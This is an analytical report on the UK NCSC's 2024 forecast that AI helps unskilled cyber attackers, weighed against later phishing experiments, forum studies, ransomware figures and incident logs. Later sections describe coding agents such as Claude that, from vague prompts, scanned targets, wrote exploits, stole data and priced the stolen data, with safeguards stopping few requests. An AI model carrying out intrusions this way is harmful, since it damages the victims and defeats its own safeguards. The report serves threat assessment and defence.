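# The UK cyber agency's 2024 judgement that AI helps unskilled attackers, and the evidence since

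## January 2024: what the assessment said about unskilled attackers

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK government's technical authority on cyber security. It is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and has operated since 2016. According to its page *What we do*, the government created it by combining parts of GCHQ, the security service MI5 and other bodies. It advises companies and the public, and helps victims of attacks recover.

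On 24 January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast of what artificial intelligence would do for attackers over the following two years. One of its key judgements about people with few technical skills was that AI "lowers the barrier for novice cyber criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists" who want to get into other people's accounts and devices and gather information. A hacker-for-hire breaks into accounts or systems for a paying client, and a hacktivist attacks computer systems for a political or social cause. The term "uplift" refers to how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it.

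When AI makes novices such as bored teenagers competent, it increases the number of attackers. This is a different problem from making an established criminal gang faster, which lets the gang do more of the harm it already does.

A team called NCSC Assessment wrote the document, drawing on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Its analysts work to standards set by the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). They considered how AI changes the effectiveness of attacks, but not attacks on AI systems or the risks organisations take on when they build AI into their own networks.

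The NCSC had seemed less worried about unskilled attackers in March 2023. *ChatGPT and large language models*, by two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J, said that chatbots would mainly save experts time, because an expert can tell when the output is wrong. It rated the risk of a less skilled attacker writing highly capable malware as low. By October 2023, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* was warning that AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering barriers for unsophisticated attackers attempting things they could not do before. The January 2024 judgement was between these two views. It said barriers were falling, but mainly at the start of an attack. The NCSC has updated its forecast twice, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (November 2026).

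### The stages of an attack and the three groups of attacker

An attacker has to complete several steps to break into a network. The best-known version of this idea is the "kill chain", which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin described in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. It has seven phases, from researching the target to carrying out the attacker's goal, and a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. The NCSC reduced the seven phases to four in *Common cyber attacks* (2016): survey the target, deliver something to it, breach it, and act inside it.

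For the 2024 assessment the analysts rated five activities:

- **Reconnaissance** is researching a target to find ways in.
- **Social engineering** is manipulating people into giving information or access. Phishing does this by deceptive message. The NCSC put passwords in the same row.
- **Tools** are malware (malicious software) and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).
- **Lateral movement** is spreading from the first compromised machine to others in the same network.
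- **Exfiltration** is copying data out of the victim's systems.

The NCSC rated each activity for three groups of attackers. Its table follows, with novices moved to the first column and all wording except the ratings shortened.

| | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
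| Intent | Opportunistic | High | High |
| Capability | Novice cyber skills, limited resources | Skilled in cyber, some limits on resources | Highly skilled in AI and cyber, well resourced |
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Significant uplift (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
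| Lateral movement | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |
| Implications | Easier entry to effective access operations at scale; more devices and accounts compromised | Gains mostly in reconnaissance, social engineering and exfiltration; will spread AI tools to novices | Best placed to use AI in advanced operations, such as generating advanced malware |

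The scale is easy to misread because "uplift" on its own ranks above "moderate uplift". The four levels, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. Two other ratings, "no uplift" and "realistic possibility of uplift", are not on the scale. The latter, used for the most capable states' tools, gives the likelihood of a gain but not its size, so readers cannot rank it against the ratings beside it.

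Novices have the table's only "significant uplift", for social engineering, and its only "no uplift", for lateral movement. The NCSC therefore expected them to get much better at initial access, the first foothold in a victim's account, device or network, but no better at spreading from there. The lateral movement rating is a little surprising, because David C and Paul J had singled out the period after a break-in as the time when a struggling criminal might ask a chatbot for advice. They had added that the advice might be wrong and get the criminal caught sooner.

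The NCSC uses "from low base" to qualify a large improvement by attackers who could do little before. Its ratings measure how much each group of attackers improves, not how capable the groups are relative to each other. A novice may improve a great deal and still be far less dangerous than a gang that has barely improved.

### How sure the NCSC was

British intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary for probability. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, traces it to a scale its analysts developed in the early 2000s. Each phrase stands for a range of percentages, with deliberate gaps between the ranges to avoid a false impression of accuracy. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a similar reason for preferring words to figures, which is that most of the analysts' judgements do not rest on quantitative data. The ranges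 are listed below, with an example of each from January 2024 where there is one.

| Phrase | Approximate probability | What the NCSC attached it to |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Sophisticated uses will stay with attackers who have good data, expertise and resources |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Novices' improved access will contribute to the ransomware threat |
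| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Highly capable states hold enough malware to train an AI model on it |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | More advanced uses will arrive before 2025 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | – |

The sentence about lower barriers cannot be placed in this table because it has no probability term, so a reader cannot tell whether the analysts were 60% or 97% sure. The NCSC stated it as a fact, in the present tense, and gave no date by which anyone could check it. In its common standards for analysts, PHIA (2025) asks for judgements that contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. PHIA published these standards fourteen months after the assessment, so it would be unfair to fault the NCSC for not meeting them, but they do show what the sentence lacks.

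In paragraph 9, the NCSC made a firmer but much narrower claim than the headline. It wrote that less-skilled attackers would "almost certainly" gain significant uplift up to 2025 in spear-phishing, which means deceptive messages aimed at particular people. This is a proper forecast, with a probability of at least 95% and an end date, but it covers only tricking people, not whether the novice can then do anything with the access.

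The NCSC was less sure about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. It judged that the improved access would "likely" contribute to the threat, meaning a probability of 55% to 75%, and did not say how large the contribution would be. The agency was less cautious in its press release on the day of publication, where it dropped the "likely" and, in another passage, applied "almost certainly" to a rise in attacks "including ransomware". *British intelligence warns AI will cause surge in ransomware volume and impact*, an article on the cyber security news site The Record, reported that the agency was "almost certain" of the increase and called this the highest confidence rating that British analysts use.

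PHIA distinguishes probability, which is how likely a statement is to be true, from confidence (high, moderate or low), which is how solid the basis for that estimate is. An analyst can think something very likely on thin evidence. The January 2024 assessment states how likely its judgements are but gives no confidence ratings.

### Why the NCSC expected novices to gain

The main argument was that generative AI, which produces new text, images or video, could already hold a convincing exchange with a victim and write the documents used as bait. Its writing lacked the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that often reveal phishing. The NCSC thought that up to 2025 everyone would find it difficult to tell whether an email or password-reset request was genuine, however much they knew about security.

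This is a good argument for uplift, but it isn't specific to novices, because a skilled hacker can also write poor English. David C and Paul J had made the point in 2023, when they suggested that fluent phishing emails might help attackers with high technical ability who lacked the language of their targets. An unskilled native speaker would gain something different from the same chatbot.

The argument applies to novices because of its second step, that publicly available models had largely removed the need for attackers to build their own. The NCSC distinguished simple uses of AI from sophisticated ones. Training an AI to produce malware that evades security filters would take high-quality exploit data, expertise and money, and very few attackers have all three, whereas anyone with a chatbot account can use it to write a persuasive email. Novices gain most on tasks simple enough for a product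 that anyone can use.

The NCSC gave all three groups the same uplift in exfiltration because AI can summarise large amounts of data quickly, which helps an attacker pick out what is worth stealing. It also expected AI to speed up the search for devices with known vulnerabilities, which are publicly disclosed software flaws that usually have a fix, though some owners have not installed it. The time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on people without it was already shrinking, and the NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would make this problem worse.

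Criminals already sold each other ready-made attack services, and the NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would do the same with AI tools, giving better capability to "anyone willing to pay". The National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's work against serious and organised crime, believed this had begun. James Babbage, its director general for threats, said in the NCSC's press release that AI services were "increasing the number of cyber criminals". His claim goes further than the assessment, in which the analysts predicted more compromised devices and accounts but did not estimate how many people would take up crime.

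All of these judgements rested on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning a system advanced enough to transform society, during the two years. The NCSC said that the assumption needed to stay under review, because a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and for zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet. The assumption matters a great deal for novices because the analysts expected malware, the search for new flaws and lateral movement to keep relying on human expertise, which novices lack. The UK government had likewise judged in October 2023 that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025.

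The NCSC also expected defenders to use AI to detect attacks and design safer systems, which it expected to offset some of the threat. It did not say by how much, and wrote that the question needed more work. So the ratings describe what attackers gain before defenders respond. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary".

### Where the table and the text disagree

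The assessment appears to contradict itself on malware and exploits. In paragraph 6, the NCSC wrote that any limited uplift in these areas would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable. In the table, however, novices get moderate uplift in the same activity, while organised crime groups get only minimal uplift. In *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning*, the journalist Phil Muncaster (2024) evidently followed the paragraph, telling security managers that this capability would probably stay with sophisticated attackers.

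Two plausible readings would reconcile the paragraph with the table, and the NCSC did not say which it meant. The first is that the paragraph may be about making tools and the table about having them. The NCSC did predict that skilled groups would pass AI tools on to novices, and in 2016 it had already described how specialised attack tools turn into off-the-shelf ones, sometimes within days of their discovery. The second is that the phrase "from low base" may explain the difference. For someone who could not write any malicious code, a crude working program is a real step up, even if a professional would find it useless. Novices still depend on skilled suppliers under the first reading, but need only the chatbot under the second.

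A smaller mismatch suggests that the analysts did not apply their own scale strictly. In paragraph 8, they judged that AI would give less capable states and most of the companies that sell to states "moderate" uplift in social engineering and exfiltration over eighteen months. The table gives the same group plain "uplift" for both, one step higher, over two years. The longer period might explain the higher rating, or paragraph 8 might use "moderate" in its everyday sense. Either way, no single cell of the table is strong evidence on its own.

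The NCSC never defined or measured uplift. Its published assessment contains no experiment, success rates or count of attacks by novices, and outsiders cannot inspect the classified part of the evidence. A later paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), defines uplift as an AI system raising an attacker to the equivalent of a higher tier, out of seven that range from a "non-technical novice" to a well-resourced state. By that definition, a novice who writes far better phishing emails but is no closer to the next tier in anything else might have no uplift, even if the uplift counted as "significant" on the NCSC's scale.

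In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. They asked experts, and AI models playing the part of experts, to estimate how AI would change four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They found no consistent pattern of AI helping low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. They also warned against basing decisions on their exact figures, which are estimates. The four quantities are still useful for interpreting the NCSC's forecast of more compromised accounts, which could come true through an increase in any of the first three.

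### What better phishing is worth: an example with invented numbers

An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of overall success is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of completing the rest once inside. Suppose a novice's phishing works 10% of the time and, when it does, the novice completes all the later stages 5% of the time. These figures and all those that follow are invented for illustration.

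- Without AI: 10% × 5% = 0.5%, or 5 successes in 1,000 attempts.
- With AI that raises phishing success to 50% and changes nothing else: 50% × 5% = 2.5%, or 25 in 1,000.
- With AI that also raises success in the later stages to 50%: 50% × 50% = 25%, or 250 in 1,000.

The second line roughly matches the NCSC's table. The novice succeeds five times as often, which is a large uplift, but still fails 975 times in 1,000. No improvement in phishing can raise the overall success rate above 5% while success rates at the later stages stay the same.

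The number of attempts and the attacker's goal both complicate this comparison. If AI also lets the novice make ten times as many attempts, the 2.5% rate produces 250 successes from 10,000 attempts, as many as the 25% rate in the third line produces from 1,000. Someone who only wants to read a stranger's email or deface a campaign group's social media page may be finished once the password works, in which case the later stages hardly matter and success rises from 10% to 50%. But those stages make up most of a ransomware attack on a company's whole network, where the difference between 2.5% and 25% depends on lateral movement and the other work that the NCSC expected people to keep doing.

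## 2024 and 2025: better phishing, but little visible change in cybercrime

Since January 2024, researchers have measured the share of people who fall for AI-written phishing emails, and it can be high. They have not measured how much AI helps a novice attacker.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, ran the main experiment of the period. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and sorted them at random into four groups:

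- The control group received ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down until email filters let it through. 12% clicked the link.
- A second group received an email by human experts, who followed published advice on persuasion. 54% clicked.
- For a third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a personal email with no human help. 54% clicked.
- The last group received emails from the same tool after a person had checked and sometimes corrected them. 56% clicked.

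The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Each automated email cost about four cents. Doing the same work by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target. They reported the same click rates in the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026).

With about 25 people in each group, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The gap between the spam and everything else is too wide to be chance, but the tie between AI and the experts could easily be luck. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored a message to each person.

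*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer and much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets, and an automated system wrote to 3,310 others at about three cents each. Everyone else received a generic email.

| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues |
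|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | – | 3.7% |
| Targeted, by an expert | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |
| Targeted, by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, by AI with human checks | 56% | – |

The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably explains some of the lower rates. Czybik and colleagues also used open models on their own hardware, so they regard 10% as a lower bound on what AI can do, but the expert still did more than twice as well as the AI.

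Of the two generic emails, the fluent AI-written one did no better than the human template. This is some evidence against the NCSC's main argument, which was that AI removes the mistakes that give phishing away. The comparison is imperfect because one email was a survey invitation and the other a password reset. The template was also competently written, so someone who writes badly might still gain from AI's fluency.

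Targeting seems to matter more, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Most people who received a generic email had no public information online. Among the 600 who did, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, so a personal email was probably closer to twice as effective as a generic one than three times. People with the most material online clicked about half as often as the rest, apparently because the AI's emails strayed from the facts it had collected. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they asked 180 US workers to rate AI-written phishing. Each extra layer of workplace detail added only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale of how convincing a message was, and wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do.

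### Why an expert's experiment cannot measure a novice's gain

None of these teams measured uplift for novices. To do so, they would have had to give unskilled people a phishing task, let half of them use a chatbot, and compare the results. Heiding and colleagues built their own software and refined their prompt until it was more than 2,000 characters long. Czybik and colleagues retrained a model on invented examples, set up plausible sender domains and had the university exempt their server from its spam filter. A novice would have to do all of this or find someone else to do it.

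There are reasons to think some novices could. Heiding and colleagues found the safeguards on commercial models easy to get around, and Czybik and colleagues considered their own system straightforward to copy. One skilled person could build such a tool and sell it to many unskilled ones. But the financial case favours attackers who are already organised. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but only for large campaigns and if the attacker recovers the cost of building the tool.

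So the experiments support what the NCSC said about the technology, but they don't show whether novices took it up. The best public record of that is on the forums where would-be criminals talk.

### What people said on cybercrime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts. "Vibercrime" is the paper's word for a future in which "vibe coding", having AI write software from plain-language requests, lets more people into cybercrime without changing how the business works.

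The researchers searched the archive for AI terms and kept 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads into 122 topics. Two researchers then read and classified about 3,200 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They used an AI model to pick out some of the threads but found that relying on its selection alone would have misled them, because it favoured long conversations about coding and missed more common uses. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026.

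They found plenty of interest in AI but little success with it. Until late 2024, sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly stripped of their safeguards or trained on criminal material. Forum members mostly asked for free access, and people who tried the products complained that it took an expert to make the code work. The apparent developers of one product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

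Mainstream chatbots were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. These users saved time on routine code because they knew what to ask for and could spot the mistakes. Novices got more out of ready-made scripts. In 2026, coding with Anthropic's model Claude became common on the forums, but Hughes and colleagues concluded from newcomers' complaints that producing anything useful still took expertise. They also cite a smaller study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, who read 160 threads and likewise found few people succeeding with custom-made criminal AI.

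AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots, romance scams and the writing of deceptive messages. This fits the NCSC's expectation that novices would gain most in social engineering. But Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of AI finding new flaws or meaningfully improving malicious code, which fits less well with the "moderate uplift" the agency expected novices to get in malware and exploits.

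### Was skill ever the barrier?

Hughes and colleagues argue that AI did so little for novices because it helped them write code, a skill most could already do without. Criminals have been selling each other easy-to-use services since the 2000s, so a beginner could rent an attack or copy a script without understanding either. The hard parts of the business are running servers, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money.

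Prices give this argument some support. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the average price of access to a hacked organisation fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. A novice with $439 can buy access without phishing or using AI. In the earlier example, that purchase would raise the chance of getting in from 10% to near certainty, provided the access works. If uplift means the gain over what an attacker could do anyway, this market makes AI's uplift smaller.

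The argument is weaker for people outside the market. The NCSC's novices have little money as well as little skill, and to buy access they would have to find a seller and trust a criminal not to cheat them, which they don't have to do to use a chatbot. A curious teenager, or someone with a grudge against a former employer, may never have considered paying for a break-in.

Beginners are also the people a forum study is most likely to miss, because they can now ask a chatbot in private instead of asking strangers for help. A quiet forum might therefore mean that AI isn't helping beginners, or that it helps them so well that they no longer need the forum. Hughes and colleagues accept that their data leave out closed groups and people who communicate only in private, and that some activity may have moved to Discord and Telegram. They reply that if the gains were real, somebody would be selling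 tools or guides on the forums by now, and that newcomers value the company of other members as much as the instruction.

That reply works better for organised crime than for people acting alone, because someone who breaks into systems alone has no reason to start selling to others. The study is good evidence that AI had not transformed the open forums by mid-2026, but it can't rule out a growing number of novices elsewhere. The cases since mid-2025 of unskilled people breaking in with AI come from investigators, not from forums.

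### Ransomware: more victims, flat payments

If AI was helping many more people break into victims' networks, the effect might show up in ransomware figures, because the NCSC thought that novices' improved access would "likely" add to the ransomware threat. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, adds up the ransoms it can find, while other firms count the victims whom gangs name on "leak sites", where they threaten to publish stolen data.

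| Period | Ransoms traced | Victims who paid | Attacks or named victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72.2% | – |
| 2024 | $892 million (first put at $813 million) | 63.8% | Steady |
| 2025 | $820 million, likely to reach $900 million | 28.8% | Up 50% |
| January–March 2026 | – | – | 2,122 victims, against 977 in early 2024 |

The 2023 total comes from ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, and the later totals come from The Record. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the share of victims who paid, and Campus Technology's *Attackers Change Tactics as Ransomware Payoffs Decline* (2025) reports the steady volume in 2024. The latest count comes from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026), which also reports a record 2,416 victims in the last quarter of 2025.

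The number of victims therefore rose within the NCSC's two-year period, mostly in the second year, while the money stayed below its 2023 level. Both facts are weak evidence about AI's effect.

The number of victims named on leak sites can rise without any increase in attacks. Gangs carry out their threats against victims who refuse to pay, so more names may only mean that fewer victims are paying, as a speaker pointed out in SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?*. If the share who pay fell from 63.8% to 28.8%, the number who refuse would rise from 362 to 712 of every 1,000 victims. If gangs named everyone who refused, the list would nearly double.

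Payments depend on victims' choices as much as on attackers' abilities. Chainalysis attributes the fall in the share of victims who pay to better incident response and pressure from regulators, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565, which kept the total roughly level.

Chainalysis thinks cheap ransomware and AI tools have lowered the barrier to entry, according to Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026). But Chainalysis also says that police action broke up several large gangs and left many small ones, often with malware so poor that victims can unlock their data without paying. One would expect many clumsy attackers whether AI was bringing in novices or the police had scattered the professionals.

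*State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, is slightly more useful evidence because it covers how the attackers got in. Malicious email and phishing together accounted for half of the attacks on 2,158 organisations, and the share that began with an exploited vulnerability fell by 14 percentage points to 18%. Better phishing would produce that pattern, but the victims could not say whether AI had written the emails or how skilled the senders were.

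### The withdrawn claim that 80% of attacks used AI

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of the ransomware attacks recorded in 2024 to attackers who used AI. The analysis covered more than 2,800 incidents, according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Two of the four researchers worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management's cyber security centre and two at the company Safe Security.

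The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper claimed without evidence that nearly every major ransomware group used AI, and said his own monitoring of many of these groups contradicted the claim. The paper also included Emotet, malware that had been inactive for years. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that specialists could not tell how the paper had established that AI was involved. In Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont says that companies which respond to incidents still see attackers getting in by the usual methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched devices. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper later in 2025 and gave its blog post about it a more neutral title.

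The figure would have meant little even with better evidence, because it counted all attacks by groups that supposedly used AI, whether or not AI mattered in them. If a gang used a chatbot to translate its ransom notes, all its attacks would be included. Most of the groups were also established gangs, so the figure couldn't show whether AI helps novices.

### The NCSC's May 2025 assessment

In its May 2025 update, the NCSC put less emphasis on phishing. It listed social engineering among the things attackers were almost certainly already using AI for. It now judged that the most significant development was highly likely to be AI that helps attackers find software flaws and write the code to exploit them.

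The agency was most confident about known vulnerabilities. It said the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks had fallen to days, and that AI would "almost certainly" shorten it further and lead to more attacks on unpatched systems. The Sophos survey so far suggests the opposite for ransomware, but it covers only that kind of crime and only the first year of the forecast.

The analysts kept the phrase "from a low base" for novices but changed the reasoning behind it. In 2024 they had expected novices to gain from both chatbots and skilled groups' tools, but in 2025 they mentioned only the tools. They thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would find ways around the safeguards on AI models and commercial security-testing software, then sell the result "as a service", which would help novices with opportunistic information gathering and disruptive attacks. The analysts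 did not include a table in 2025, so readers cannot compare the size of the expected gain with the 2024 ratings.

This makes the forecast easier to check, because it depends on a market that outsiders can look for. Up to mid-2026, Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware or attack tools with built-in AI for sale on the open forums. Repackaged chatbots with fewer restrictions had been on sale for years, but they still leave the novice to carry out the attack. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation by Lin and colleagues that examined 212 such services, all running on eight underlying systems.

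The NCSC also judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" (25% to 35%) before 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. This judgement covers only advanced attacks, which a novice rarely needs because many organisations have weak passwords and unpatched machines. The NCSC gave no probability that AI could take an unskilled person all the way through a simple break-in at one of these organisations.

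## Mid-2025 to summer 2026: unskilled people break in with AI agents

A novice who asks a chatbot for a hacking program gets the code but still has to run it, work out why it failed and know what to ask next. Newcomers on the forums got stuck at these steps. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools and carries out many steps towards a goal by itself. Coding agents built for programmers, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, run commands on a computer, read the error messages and try again, so the user only has to say what result they want.

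AI agents make the most difference late in an attack. A phishing email needs little more than good writing, but inside a network each step depends on what the last one found, so written advice is little use to someone who can't interpret the results. In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would give novices no uplift in lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others on the same network. From mid-2025, investigators began to publish cases of people with little apparent skill getting further than they could have with better phishing alone.

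### Fourteen companies and more than 1,000 sessions

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) is one of the fullest records of an unskilled attacker using AI agents. A friend of the researchers found an intruder using their server to attack other systems, and copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine. The intruder had installed Claude Code and Codex on the server, so the folder held their complete logs: what he typed, which tools the agents ran, the models' written reasoning and the requests they blocked. The logs covered more than 1,000 sessions, so OALABS had Claude write a program to help sort them.

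The attacker had stolen the Claude installation too. It belonged to a software developer who had been using it to design websites. The attacker broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026 and copied the entire installation to his own server two weeks later. His folder also contained other people's Claude installations, so he had probably done this repeatedly.

His typical instructions were as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), and BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (2026) adds that they were full of typing and grammar mistakes. From these, the agents, mostly Claude, worked out how to carry out the attacks. They looked up which services a target exposed to the internet, identified likely flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the access worked,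 and copied out data and passwords. After each success, Claude wrote a report on how it had got in and estimated in dollars what the data might sell for. It ranked several victims by projected value in a file titled "Goldmine". The models' safeguards blocked ten requests in all and failed to stop most of this activity.

He was much more successful at breaking in than at making money. The agents eventually gave him options such as extortion and selling the data, but the logs contain no sign that he earned anything. He also tried and failed to steal about $4 million from a Bitcoin wallet. This fits the view of Hughes and colleagues that the hard part of cybercrime is the business around it. According to BGR, Claude never agreed to one of his requests, which was for data from the accounts of a particular person and their family.

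The attacker revealed his identity through his mistakes. He kept his agents on a machine whose real owner could copy everything on it. He had asked the same Claude agent to edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent.

OALABS concluded that the agents supplied much of the technical ability the attacker appeared to lack. That is probably right, although we can't tell from the logs what he would have managed without them. A skilled hacker in a hurry might also type "recon this", and this one knew enough to run agents remotely on other people's servers. Nobody has published how strong the 14 companies' defences were. Still, his instructions had almost no technical content, and the agents carried out the steps from first research to stealing data. In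 the earlier invented example, this kind of help would raise the chance of completing the later stages as well as the chance of getting in.

OALABS estimates that the models he used were at least a generation behind the frontier, and thinks that less restrictive models, such as China's Kimi, could probably do the same work.

### A ransomware seller and 600 firewalls

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) had described a UK-based seller who was just as dependent on AI but sold attack tools rather than carrying out the attacks. The seller had advertised ransomware on dark web forums since at least January 2025. The program alone cost $400, a kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software $1,200.

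Anthropic inferred from the seller's use of Claude that the seller had little skill. The person apparently could not write the encryption, or fix the program when it broke, without the model's help. Relying on Claude doesn't quite prove a lack of skill, since many good programmers now let AI write their code. Anthropic banned the seller's accounts. It judged the malware capable but did not say how many people bought it or whether anyone used it on a victim.

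The supplier in this case had little skill and sold ordinary ransomware that AI had written, whereas the NCSC had forecast that skilled groups would supply novices.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes the largest case by number of victims. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. They searched the internet for exposed login pages and tried common passwords on accounts that required only a password, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

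Their next steps bear more directly on the 2024 ratings. They used passwords from the firewalls to enter victims' internal networks, and at several organisations they broke into the central system that controls staff accounts. They also went after backup servers, possibly to prepare for ransomware. At one point they gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan for lateral movement to machines they had not been able to enter. Amazon doesn't say whether the plan worked.

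Amazon could see this because the attackers had left their plans, notes and code on a publicly accessible server. Its analysts rated the attackers' underlying skill as low to medium, which may be a little above the NCSC's novice. They cited clumsy code that failed on unusual inputs, but they also took the clumsiness as a sign that AI had written it, so it is weak evidence of the attackers' own skill. The attackers' notes are better evidence, because they record repeated failures against patched systems and closed ports. Amazon also found that the attackers could not compile exploits or repair an attack that had gone wrong. When the simplest automated methods failed, they moved on to an easier victim.

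The attacker in the OALABS case seems to have got past that obstacle, because Claude both wrote custom exploits and ran them. The attackers Amazon reported on got accurate commands from AI but struggled to adapt them when a network differed from the plan. This may be how having an agent differs in practice from having very good instructions.

### The logs come from careless people

OALABS and Amazon both got their evidence from attackers who failed to protect it. So did the broadest study of the period, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported in August that the study's material came from files hackers had accidentally exposed online.

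People who leave their logs in the open are probably less skilled, on average, than people who don't, so collections of such logs may exaggerate the share of novices among attackers who use AI. They also leave out careful beginners, and many who failed and so gave nobody a reason to investigate. Carelessness can both put a person into the evidence and then be taken as proof of inexperience, as happened with the CV in the OALABS case. The logs can establish that people with little skill break into companies with AI agents, but not how many do or what share of them succeed.

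Talos collected the prompt logs that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on a computer. It calls the collection significant but doesn't say how many logs or people it includes. Its analysts sorted the activity into three kinds: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and searching for vulnerabilities. They also judged individual users' skill from their requests and how they handled the results.

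| What the person was doing | Skill, as Talos judged it | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Building a tool to flood targets with traffic | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool, and apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs; the model then resisted further work |
| Running a mass email system | Intermediate to advanced at email, novice to intermediate at programming | A working system with persistent faults, many caused by the AI's earlier changes |
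| Collecting passwords and keys from web servers | Novice to intermediate programmer, intermediate attacker | Data from 54 targets, from a list of 9,180 |
| Testing websites, perhaps not always with permission | Junior to intermediate in security, weaker at programming | About 1.9 million passwords tried, no successful login |

Talos concluded that what a person can do with AI depends largely on the skill they already have. Novices produced malicious tools that technically worked but did little, and they could not improve them. Skilled users built systems that surprised the analysts. One toolkit, Hephaestus, carried out attacks from initial research to lasting access without human action. Its operators compromised several victims, mostly in Southeast Asia.

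These are judgements about examples, and Talos had no record of what the same people could do without AI. Few of them were novices at everything. The email operator understood how providers filter and limit bulk mail, noticed when the AI's statistics were implausible, and mainly lacked the ability to program. Another person, who searched for flaws to report for reward money, had no such knowledge and could only tell the model to "be creative". The examples suggest that people who are expert in one part of an attack and beginners in another may be among those AI helps most, and they don't obviously fit any of the NCSC's three groups.

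### How novices can gain a lot and still trail experts

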